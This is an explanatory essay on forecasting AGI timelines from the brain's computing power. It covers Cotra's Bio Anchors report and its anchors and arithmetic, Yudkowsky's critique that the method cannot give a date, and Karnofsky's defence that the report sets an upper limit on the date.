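# The argument that AGI forecasts based on the brain's computing power always predict arrival a few decades away

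## How a forecast from the brain's computing power works

A brain-compute forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can, will become possible. The forecaster takes an amount of computation from biology, such as the work a human brain does in one second or over one lifetime, and estimates the year when computers will supply that much at a price somebody would pay. The roboticist Hans Moravec published such a forecast in 1988. The most detailed one is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. It is usually called Bio Anchors.

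Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in December 2021 that the method cannot work because the amount of computation AGI needs depends on an algorithm nobody has yet. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defended the report later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

### The two lines

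The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the work done and FLOP per second measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse.

The method appeals to forecasters because they can count FLOP but have no way to measure how far a laboratory is from AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarizes Cotra's report in *Grokking Bioanchors*, which presents computation as a key bottleneck on progress and so as a concrete proxy for the vaguer question of when AI will transform the world.

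The forecaster plots two lines over time. The first is the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to build AGI with the methods known in a given year. It slopes down because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation, a trend known as algorithmic progress. The second is the computation a rich buyer could afford, which is the buyer's budget for one project multiplied by the FLOP per dollar. It slopes up as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The crossing date is the year the lines meet.

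The forecast uses biology only to set the starting height of the requirement line, and the rest consists of guesses about budgets, chips and algorithms.

### Running a mind and training one

Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his Astral Codex Ten summary of Cotra's report: the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each synapse passes a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP. That puts the middle of the range at 10^15 FLOP per second.

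When Alexander wrote, a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 operations per second. If running speed were all that mattered, that would have been more than enough hardware for a human-level mind. Moravec based his forecast on running speed in this way.

It leaves out training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns by working through examples and changing those numbers a little each time, which takes vastly more computation than using the finished network. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take tens to hundreds of years on the sort of machine that is powerful enough to run it.

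The forecaster therefore needs a biological counterpart to training, and there is more than one candidate. A person learns from birth to about the age of 32, or for roughly 10^9 seconds, and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second over that time does 10^24 FLOP. But natural selection had already shaped the brain before birth, so one could instead count the computation of every nervous system over the course of evolution. Cotra's figure for that is 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the lifetime figure. Most of the difficulty in such a forecast is choosing a point between the two.

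### Six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) set out six biological quantities, or "anchors", that could each guide a guess about training compute, and spread her credence over them. Open Philanthropy had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, and the work grew out of discussions with the foundation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. In her cover note, Cotra takes sole responsibility for the conclusions, describes the text as work in progress and says it is not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

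She forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She has in mind a tenfold increase in the growth rate, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She estimates the FLOP needed to train one such system with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, then accounts for algorithmic progress.

Three of the anchors rest on neural networks as researchers already build them. For these Cotra uses one formula:

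training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience at human speed. Cotra sets it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient. Christiano had found that human technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times more energy than their natural counterparts. P is the number of parameters. Existing networks do roughly the same amount of computation per parameter, so a model with that F should have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α are constants fitted to earlier training runs, and K × P^α is the number of separate stretches of experience the model has to learn from. With α at about 0.8, the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to the size of the model.

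The remaining term, H, is the "effective horizon", or how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, while judging how well someone founded a company might take ten years. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and thinks anything from one second to several years plausible.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a human in nearly every job that involves language. She thinks a transformative system would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that engineers are unlikely to write such a learning procedure by hand, so they would have to train a model until it had learned how to learn. Evolution gave animals this ability through feedback that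 came once per generation, which probably meant months or years over the relevant stretch of history.

But she lists ways to shorten the wait. Human judges can reward a good early move before the outcome is known, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Long decisions may break down into short reasoning steps that can be learned separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. A lot of paid work, such as customer service calls, already consists of short tasks.

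Ajeya Cotra was unsure which horizon length to assume, so she used three anchors, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each horizon is about a thousand times longer than the last, and the training computation grows by somewhat more than that.

| Anchor | What sets the size | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
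| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
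| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | not estimated | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing by about a thousand, because current models need much more experience than people do and because babies are born with useful expectations about faces, objects and perhaps language.

She then adjusts the forecast with an economic argument. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would have bought it by now. So she rules out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of values from there to 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime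 anchor's probability and raises its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removes about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and hardly changes the others. The argument is strong for a run that costs $1 million, but a run at the top of the discounted range would have cost about $10 billion at 2020 prices, and one can reasonably doubt that any company would have tried it.

The genome anchor reflects the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes but produces a far larger brain, so perhaps engineers could train a similarly compact description instead of a full brain-sized network. Cotra doubts that anyone could design this soon. A mouse's genome is about the same size, so if the idea worked, training a model that learns new video games as a person does should have cost only a few million dollars,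 but nobody had produced one. She keeps the anchor mainly as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training would need long horizons.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation done by all animals at once. She treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm that does about 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumes 10^21 of them are alive at any moment. Nematodes are so numerous that those alive today do about as much computing as all living humans. She says she spent the least time on this anchor. She thinks engineers could beat natural selection fairly easily by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, but she doesn't lower the figure to reflect this. One reason is that the figure may omit other computing requirements, and she calls leaving it unchanged "an easy fudge" to make up for them.

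Cotra assigns the last 10% to the chance that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough with 2020 methods. She thinks 25% would also be defensible but sees no case for 50%. In the later calculation, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive before 2100 in this scenario.

She acknowledges that the weights are judgments. She starts from the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default", estimates an 80% chance that this much computation or less would suffice, and divides the 80% among that anchor and the ones requiring less computation according to how plausible each seems.

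### Prices, budgets and the crossing date

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the growth rates that Cotra used. In her forecast, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly until it reaches a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows 3% a year. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Algorithmic progress halves the computation required for training every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

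Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The amount fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every sixteen months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, since nobody can optimise directly for a system that does not exist yet. She conceded in her report that she had given this input less thought than any other, and the error in it turned out to matter a great deal.

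A simplified calculation starts from the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP for the training run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the run would have cost $100 trillion. The calculation assumes that from then on the price of computation halves every two and a half years and better algorithms halve the FLOP required every three years. By 2035 computation is 64 times cheaper and the run needs 32 times less of it, so the cost has fallen to about $50 billion. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches $32 billion in 2035 and matches the falling cost about six months later.

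Cotra did this with probability distributions instead of single numbers, and took a weighted average of the results. The resulting curve shows, for each year, the probability that somebody could afford the necessary training run. Astral Codex Ten reports 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Hadshar reports 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 for the same curve. It flattens late in the century because Cotra limited how far algorithms and chips can improve. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, progress reaches those limits after roughly 45 and 50 years, and from then on only economic growth raises the probability. The same post notes that the evolution anchor alone does not reach 50% until about 2090.

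Alexander and Hadshar each tested how far the date moves when someone else picks the inputs. Alexander used the spreadsheet Cotra had published. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to the one he liked least, cut the spending cap to a tenth of its value, and slowed both economic growth and the fall in chip prices. He also made algorithms improve faster. The median slipped only to about 2065, but some of his changes push the date in opposite directions, so this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Hadshar used forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests), who expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and chip prices to halve every 4.1 years. With Cotra's table of anchors unchanged, the median moved to about 2090.

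### Which figures are the report's

Later accounts of Bio Anchors differ on details. The report has six anchors, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) lists five. Cotra's median for the evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, while the 2026 post gives 10^45, and 10^43 also circulates. Alexander's 2022 summary gives the correct evolution figure, but its figures for the three neural-network anchors (10^30, 10^33 and 10^36) are ten to a hundred times too low, and its lifetime figure is the unadjusted 10^24.

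Sources give the median in Cotra's report as 2050, 2052 or 2053. The model's output is 2052, and the 2026 post uses 2053 for what is evidently the same curve. The 2050 date is Cotra's own view of when transformative AI would arrive. Hadshar reports it separately from the model's output, but Yudkowsky's essay gives it as the report's median estimate.

The two years, though close, are estimates of different things. The curve gives the chance that the computation for one route is affordable by a given year, assuming business as usual in prices, spending and algorithms. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in his reply, Cotra expects the curve to overstate the chance that AGI has arrived by years like 2025, when data, testing or regulation could hold a project back even if it had the money. She expects it to understate the chance for years like 2075, because by then somebody would probably have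 found another route. She judged that these errors roughly offset each other and took the curve as a rough central estimate of the arrival date. By August 2022 she had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

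## Yudkowsky's argument that the method cannot give a date

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an invented dialogue in which a character called Eliezer argues with Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Yudkowsky wrote all the dialogue, so the other characters make only the arguments he chose for them, though he does give them some good points. He objects each time that the forecaster has worked hard on a number that does not determine when AGI arrives.

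### Three quantities and one graph

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: the computing power available over time, what people know about cognition and algorithms over time, and the computing power needed to build AGI at each level of knowledge. Computing power has followed fairly steady curves for decades, and anyone can extend them. He thinks nobody can draw the other two curves, and that lacking either one is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

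He never writes this as a formula, but it goes easily into one. Let H(t) be the computation a builder can afford in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(k) the computation that a builder with knowledge k would need. AGI becomes possible in

the first year t in which H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

These are the same rising and falling lines as in Cotra's forecast. Yudkowsky agrees that they should cross at some point, so he is confident that AGI will come eventually. To get a date, a forecaster also needs to know how far apart the lines are and how fast the gap is closing.

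Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the largest affordable training run is 10^24 FLOP in 2020 and grows tenfold every four years. Suppose also that training AGI with 2020's knowledge would take 10^36 FLOP, and that steady improvements cut this tenfold every eight years. AGI would then become affordable in 2052. If somebody also found a method in 2030 that needed a million times less computation, the date would move to 2036.

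| Year | Affordable FLOP | FLOP needed, steady progress only | FLOP needed, with a new method in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^24 | 10^36 | 10^36 |
| 2028 | 10^26 | 10^35 | 10^35 |
| 2036 | 10^28 | 10^34 | 10^28 |
| 2044 | 10^30 | 10^33 | 10^27 |
| 2052 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^26 |

Both cases use the same hardware column, and their requirement curves are identical until 2030, so a forecaster in 2020 with perfect data on the present could not have told them apart. The example understates the difficulty, because it assumes the forecaster knows the starting requirement. With these slopes, every factor of ten in that requirement moves the date by two years and eight months, so the gap between Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure (10^24 FLOP) and her evolution figure (10^41) would move it by about 45 years.

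Yudkowsky uses Moravec's forecast as an example of an accurate hardware projection that gave the wrong date for AGI. Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second, working from the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky notes that they reached it in 2008, which is impressive for a forecast made twenty years earlier, but AGI did not follow. In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Moravec had not really predicted AGI by 2010. Even if Christiano is right, reaching Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed did not produce AGI in 2008.

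Yudkowsky's Moravec character has a decent answer to this. Because hardware improves exponentially, an estimate that is wrong by three orders of magnitude moves the date by only ten years. The answer works if his mistake was to measure the brain inaccurately. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is to base the forecast on the brain's computing power at all, in which case the error has no such limit, and the date could as easily move towards 2000 as towards 2020.

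Cotra's model fits the formula, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether anybody can estimate R, which she defined in a comment on the essay. Her definition supposes that a good research team, about the size of the one behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, sets out in a given year to solve some task. The team may get a huge budget, possibly more money than exists, to spend on computation, data and low-skilled labour at that year's prices. The compute requirement for that year, R, is the amount of computation the team would buy with the smallest budget that would let it succeed after a few years of work. Cotra admitted that the definition is convoluted, and said it was the best she could do after about ten hours' thought.

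It does at least make R a real quantity. But nobody can run the experiment for AGI, and she has to fill the gap with anchors and a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objects to both. He expects that whoever builds AGI, if it takes until 2040, will use a method Cotra does not know, and that this method will not simply be hers with a discount. (He supports this with two tests on past systems, GPT-2 and AlphaGo, which he thinks a steady discount fails.)

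Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that the computation behind AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, so most of the change over time probably comes from computation. He thinks forecasts based on inputs have done fairly well by the low standards of technology forecasting. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that a constant number of researchers still adds to knowledge every year, so a flat labour curve is no reason to leave algorithms out. Shulman pointed to experiments that compare old and new software on old and new hardware, and said that hardware tends to account for more of the progress in them. I think this is a good reason to model H carefully, but it does not show how high R is.

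### What evolution needed

A biological anchor is supposed to supply the missing estimate of how much computation AGI needs. Yudkowsky thinks it is one data point about how much computation natural selection used to arrive at a general intelligence, by methods very alien to those of engineers. He compares the forecaster to somebody who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Moravec, for example, produced a figure for the retina because he could study the retina.

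The strongest reply is that evolution turned something like a chimpanzee's brain into a human one without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to build human-level intelligence with about the same hardware, or with one or two orders of magnitude more. Yudkowsky's character answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched a spider's agility and vision. They had the hardware but did not, because nobody knew how to use it.

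The internet poster of 2006 tries to repair Moravec's argument by counting evolution's computation instead of one brain's, and gets about 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure. Yudkowsky considers this nearly the same mistake as Moravec's, because people who invent new programs and then let them learn use computation so differently from natural selection that comparing the totals is pointless.

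Karnofsky found this hard to understand. He replied that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the figure has some relevance even if it makes a poor median. He seems right on that point, because if evolution's total would suffice, R is no higher than that total. But an upper limit of 10^41 or 10^43 FLOP is far more than any laboratory could afford, and Yudkowsky objects to using it as a central estimate.

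Yudkowsky also does not think that several anchors are better than one. He illustrates this with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Suppose the law were exactly true, and someone estimated that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people alive have 190. They would conclude that the world has fifteen years left. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate of 200 is worthless. Guessing it in five more ways, each with wide error bars, would produce a smoother curve without adding any knowledge. He worries that the extra estimates make things worse, because readers give more authority to a long report with many alternative calculations.

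That last point is a little unfair to Cotra, who stated plainly which of her inputs were guesses. It also proves less than Yudkowsky wants, because it assumes the biological estimates are worthless, which is the question in dispute. If they are, averaging them doesn't help.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky challenges the method by comparing computation with electricity. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should use 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Yudkowsky argues that if reasoning from equal consumption of a resource were valid in general, it should be as valid for energy as for computation. Because it fails for energy, he concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

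The obvious objection is that brains and computers use energy in quite different ways. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that they will use computation in quite different ways too. The energy comparison looks absurd because people know that humans turn food into a chemical fuel, which neurons use to pump ions across their membranes, while chips push current through transistors. Nobody knows in similar detail how a brain uses computation or how the first AGI will. He thinks a forecaster who learned those details would find equally vast differences and abandon the comparison, and should therefore abandon it now.

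People do argue from the brain's energy use, though usually to show that AGI is far off. *Energetics of the brain and AI* quotes a writer who calculated that a computer with the storage and processing of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of what all of humanity consumes. Since the brain uses about 10 watts, he concluded that thinking machines would need an architecture very unlike existing computers and would not compete with consciousness soon. His conclusion is the opposite of Moravec's, but both writers assume that the machine must do roughly what the brain does.

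Karnofsky answered by listing what would have to be true before he took a power-based forecast seriously:

- There would be a sensible way to count only the power that goes into useful computing.
- AI would get systematically better as that power increased.
- AI systems would just now be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use, and just now be starting to succeed at things like vision and speech recognition.
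- They would have begun to show insect-like abilities at around the time they used insect-like amounts of power.
- No better measure with the same properties would be available.

In that world he would be interested in such a method as one tool among others. He thinks all of this is roughly true of computation, which is why he is interested in Bio Anchors. He also sees more reason in advance to expect human scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of power, which depends on hardware.

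I think Karnofsky is right on the narrow point that computation is more relevant than power. Researchers have a long record of getting better AI by using more computation, and no comparable record for power except where the power runs more computation. The comparison therefore does not refute every argument from a biological amount of computation. But the trend shows only that more computation helps, so the forecaster still has to justify the further assumption that a machine with the brain's computing power, or a thousand times more, will have the brain's abilities.

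For example, Karnofsky's insect-like systems came decades after the supercomputers that Yudkowsky compared with spiders, so he and Yudkowsky can both be right about the facts. If so, there was a long delay between having the hardware and knowing what to do with it, and nobody had a graph that could predict that delay.

### Whether the brain sets a floor

Yudkowsky also denies the weaker claim that AGI needs at least as much computation as a brain does. He is very confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

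Yudkowsky gives several reasons, the best of which concerns speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does on the timescale of perception, such as recognising a face, takes at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A machine that does 1,000 operations in sequence can always imitate one that does 1,000 at once, but the reverse often fails because some steps need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky imagines writing a spreadsheet for a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second. It might need a billion processors to be usable, but that would be because the machine suited the job so badly, and the number would be very little help in estimating how much computing a spreadsheet needs.

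Precision has a similar asymmetry. Transistors can add two 16-bit numbers exactly. Neurons presumably could too, but it would take more of them because synapses are noisy.

His other argument is that brains are inefficient. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to perfectly efficient. But brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again, and he estimates that their computation is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The biological software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to be even less optimized, probably under 1% of what is possible.

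Jacob Cannell, another writer on LessWrong, disputed the thermodynamic claim in a comment on the essay. The relevant limit is Landauer's, the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Cannell pointed out that cells use about one molecule of fuel per bit to copy DNA, which is within a factor of ten of that limit and is a reason to expect neurons to be efficient too. He calculated that neurons signal at only about three times the voltage of thermal noise, against roughly thirty times for digital chips. A synapse also does something closer to multiplying two numbers than to flipping a switch, which takes many times more energy. Given this and the energy needed to move signals along wires, he thought it was not at all clear that the brain was far from the limit.

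Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy had interviewed the year before leaned toward the opposite view. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert describes the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit down its length, and expects it to be very far from the theoretical limit. He also notes that some biological processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient, so Cannell's DNA example does not automatically carry over to neurons. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

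The argument went on for years. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to a later post in which Cannell called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on the subject. In 2023 a LessWrong user offered a prize for checking Cannell's numbers, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One critic objected that losses in ordinary coaxial cable are 200 times lower than Cannell's figure for wiring. Cannell answered that his figure was for very thin wires, and that coaxial cable is far thicker than any wiring in a brain or a chip.

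Who is right matters little for the date of AGI. Adele Lopez, another commenter, told Cannell that he had shown at most that brains use energy efficiently, when the question was how efficiently they use computation. Each switching operation in a calculator, for example, may use more energy than a neuron's spike, but the calculator needs so few of them that it multiplies two four-digit numbers with much less energy than a person does. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* distinguishes energy efficiency from several other kinds, including software efficiency, meaning how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. Software efficiency is the kind that would change R, but Cannell says the essay does not directly address it.

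Lopez's point also weakens Yudkowsky's side, as Cannell pointed out, because Yudkowsky was the one who had brought up energy. If efficiency in joules is a poor guide to efficiency in operations, then the factor of half a million is weak evidence that a mind could run on fewer operations. The argument from slow, parallel neurons does not have this problem.

But even that argument concerns what a skilled builder could do, and Yudkowsky does not claim that the first builders will be skilled. In the 1988 part of the dialogue, he says they might use more or less hardware than a human brain. Karnofsky accepted that much more efficient software may be possible in principle, but he would not bet on AGI in the coming decades running over a hundred times more efficiently than the brain. So AGI could probably, in principle, run on less computing power than the brain, but nobody knows whether the first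 AGI will use more or less.

Cannell largely agreed with Yudkowsky on the main question. He believes chips are at or near the brain's level. If so, there is less uncertainty about hardware, and most of what remains is about algorithms. In reply to Shulman, he added that the important advances in algorithms tend to change how performance scales with computation rather than bring steady percentage gains. He thought Yudkowsky was making this point, "and rightly so".

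### What Moravec could not have known

The Open Philanthropy character thinks Moravec failed because he forgot about training. It considers the omission so obvious that he must have wanted not to see it.

Yudkowsky replies that this looks obvious only to someone who has never known any method except deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 1988, a programmer who wanted a chess program wrote a procedure for searching through possible moves and ran it. He might add a book of openings, or play trial games to adjust the value of a knight relative to a bishop. There was no separate phase that used thousands or millions of times more computation than playing. Neural networks existed, but researchers could train only about three layers, because in deeper networks the correction signals shrank to almost nothing or grew far too large as they passed back through the layers.

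The change was still hard to see in 2006. That October, Netflix, then a film-rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. The contest had much of what machine-learning researchers now take for granted, including a large public dataset, a separate test set, and a single error score to reduce. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about six families. One family looked for similar customers or films, another broke the table of ratings down into a few underlying factors, and some of the models were small neural networks.

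There was then no standard way to use far more computation to get better answers, such as training one model 107 times as large. Wider networks did not help much, and deeper ones did not work. The year the contest began, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were starting to publish a way of preparing a network's parameters, layer by layer, that made somewhat deeper networks trainable. Yudkowsky dates the deep-learning revolution from that work. The revolution produced the method that Cotra's neural-network anchors assume.

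Yudkowsky had missed this as well. In 1999 he expected an AGI to learn a great deal, but he thought it would do so while it was thinking.

A new paradigm can change which computation R counts, as well as lower R. Moravec had no reason to estimate training computation, because the methods of his day used hardly any. Some paradigms may have no finite R. Yudkowsky's example is support vector machines, a popular technique of the 1990s and 2000s, whose answers stopped improving however much computation they were given. He argues that the first AGI may not have properties that correspond to the terms in Cotra's training formula, and that a significant part of it might not be a neural network.

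Karnofsky gave less weight to the history of paradigm changes. When he wrote, deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been one of the main approaches, in and out of fashion, for as long as the field had existed. He suspected that paradigms changed more often before 2012 because none of them worked very well, so he thought it odd to be confident that a new one would arrive by 2040.

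The record since then favours Karnofsky on this point. In its 2026 look back, Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's report was right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger networks and more training would keep improving results, and that the report's assumptions mostly held up where contemporaries challenged them. But it no longer finds the report's date plausible. A forecaster can apparently pick the right paradigm and still get the year wrong, which fits the three-factor argument better than it fits the history of paradigms.

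### Two years' warning

Yudkowsky rejects the method but does not offer another one. He thinks a forecaster can sometimes know that something will happen, but almost never when. People foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Two years before each of them, he says, some people were saying it was fifty years away, and others had been expecting it soon for decades. Anybody could worry about a pandemic in general, but even in October 2019 nobody could have said that one would start the next month.

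Yudkowsky therefore argues that people should adopt a policy that works with no more than two years' notice, unless they know something important about the technology that the rest of the world does not. He says those who are not watching the warning signs closely should expect even less notice. He allows that some researchers may know such secrets and could make better forecasts, but he would expect them to make bold predictions about the nearer future too, which others could check before AGI arrives.

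The advice is probably sound for anybody whose plans would fail if AGI came early, but the two-year estimate has little support. It is based on a handful of famous inventions, which he recalls without a systematic count, and a few technologies that arrived on schedule would weaken it. It also doesn't follow from the formula. People who didn't know R in 2020 could still learn a lot about it by, say, five years before the crossing, if systems start to do more and more of what an AGI would do.

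The Open Philanthropy character objects that it has given only a wide spread of probabilities, which doesn't require precise timing, and that everyone who makes plans relies on some such spread, including Yudkowsky. He concedes this. He has never tried to come up with a median year, and he thinks naming one is harmful, but he admits that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten notes that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. When the character presses him, he says that his view that the report's date is too late is separate from his argument that its method gives no date.

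Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, suggested a change to the method in the comments. He drops the six anchors, keeps Cotra's crossing model, and enters his own probabilities for how many orders of magnitude of computation AGI would take. He says he needs some distribution because he has to advise people on decisions like whether to go to graduate school, and he knows of no better framework for producing it.

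Adam Shimi, who had written at length on how Yudkowsky reasons, answered that Kokotajlo's version removes the biology but still requires someone to say how much computation AGI needs. Yudkowsky thinks this is nearly impossible to know until people can almost build AGI. Shimi thought that evidence about the amount might change Yudkowsky's mind, but he saw none in the thread. Kokotajlo's version does at least make it clear that the date rests on one person's guess about R, which is harder to notice when the guess is presented as a count of synapses.

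## The defenders' reply that the report limits the date and does not name it

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard of Bio Anchors but still defends it. He thinks a forecaster can use the report to set rough limits on when AGI will arrive, so that some dates would be surprising and some probabilities hard to defend, but he gives up the idea that it picks out the year. He repeated this case in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he complained that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions that Cotra never made.

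### One expensive route

Cotra models transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, in which a brain-sized network learns the hardest human tasks by trial and error. Karnofsky thinks almost certainly nobody will build it that way. He guesses that narrow systems, such as speech recognition and translation, will prove useful first and bring in money, attention and data about how people use them. Researchers would then build broader systems, partly through new designs and partly through larger training runs. Eventually a combination of AIs, not the product of any single run, would automate enough of science to transform the economy.

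Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's model leaves out a lot. A project also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task, and arranging the tries might be prohibitively difficult. But a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps borrowed from neuroscience, could make the enormous training run unnecessary. Climate modellers, as he understands it, make a best guess for each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combine the guesses into a prediction. By contrast, Cotra's model ignores known factors that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't think it can find the most likely year.

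His defence relies on a simpler argument. Let T be the year in which transformative AI arrives, and B the year in which the enormous run would first work. Builders can take any route they like, so T is the earliest date among all the routes, and

T ≤ B.

An estimate of B therefore sets an upper limit on T, even if nobody takes that route. Similarly, a traveller who can walk to the next town in four hours knows without checking the bus timetable that the journey takes four hours at most.

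Cotra makes this argument herself. In a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes, she writes that once one route is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". She applies this to a new paradigm that does not build on current machine learning, and to a future in which many separate technologies together transform the economy. She treats each anchor as a level of difficulty and assumes there are many "unknown unknown" ways to succeed at that level besides the one she describes.

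Karnofsky therefore objects to the Open Philanthropy character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, who says the field has found the paradigm that will very likely produce AGI. He is right that Cotra's argument doesn't need this. But her training formula comes from neural networks, and the inequality is useful only if the enormous training run would work. She bases that assumption on the theoretical feasibility of local search, a method that makes many small changes to a system and keeps the ones that help. Yudkowsky thinks a scaled-up GPT would probably stall, while Karnofsky thinks something not too far from that design would be a strong contender.

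### Why Cotra did not move the date earlier

If T can't be later than B, the chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given year is at least the chance that the enormous run would have worked by then. Cotra accepts this, and says that on this argument her probabilities should be too low. But her curve shows the chance that somebody can afford the computation, which is a slightly different thing. Let A be the first year in which somebody can. The project may still lack something else in that year, so

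B ≥ A.

The two inequalities don't settle whether T comes before or after A. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody can afford the run by 2052, and that in one in five of those cases the project lacks the data or the permission to go ahead. The chance that the run has worked by 2052 is then 40%. If a cheaper route succeeds by then in one in six of the remaining cases, the total chance of success is back at 50%. These numbers are invented, but Cotra reasons in much the same way when she treats the curve as a rough central estimate.

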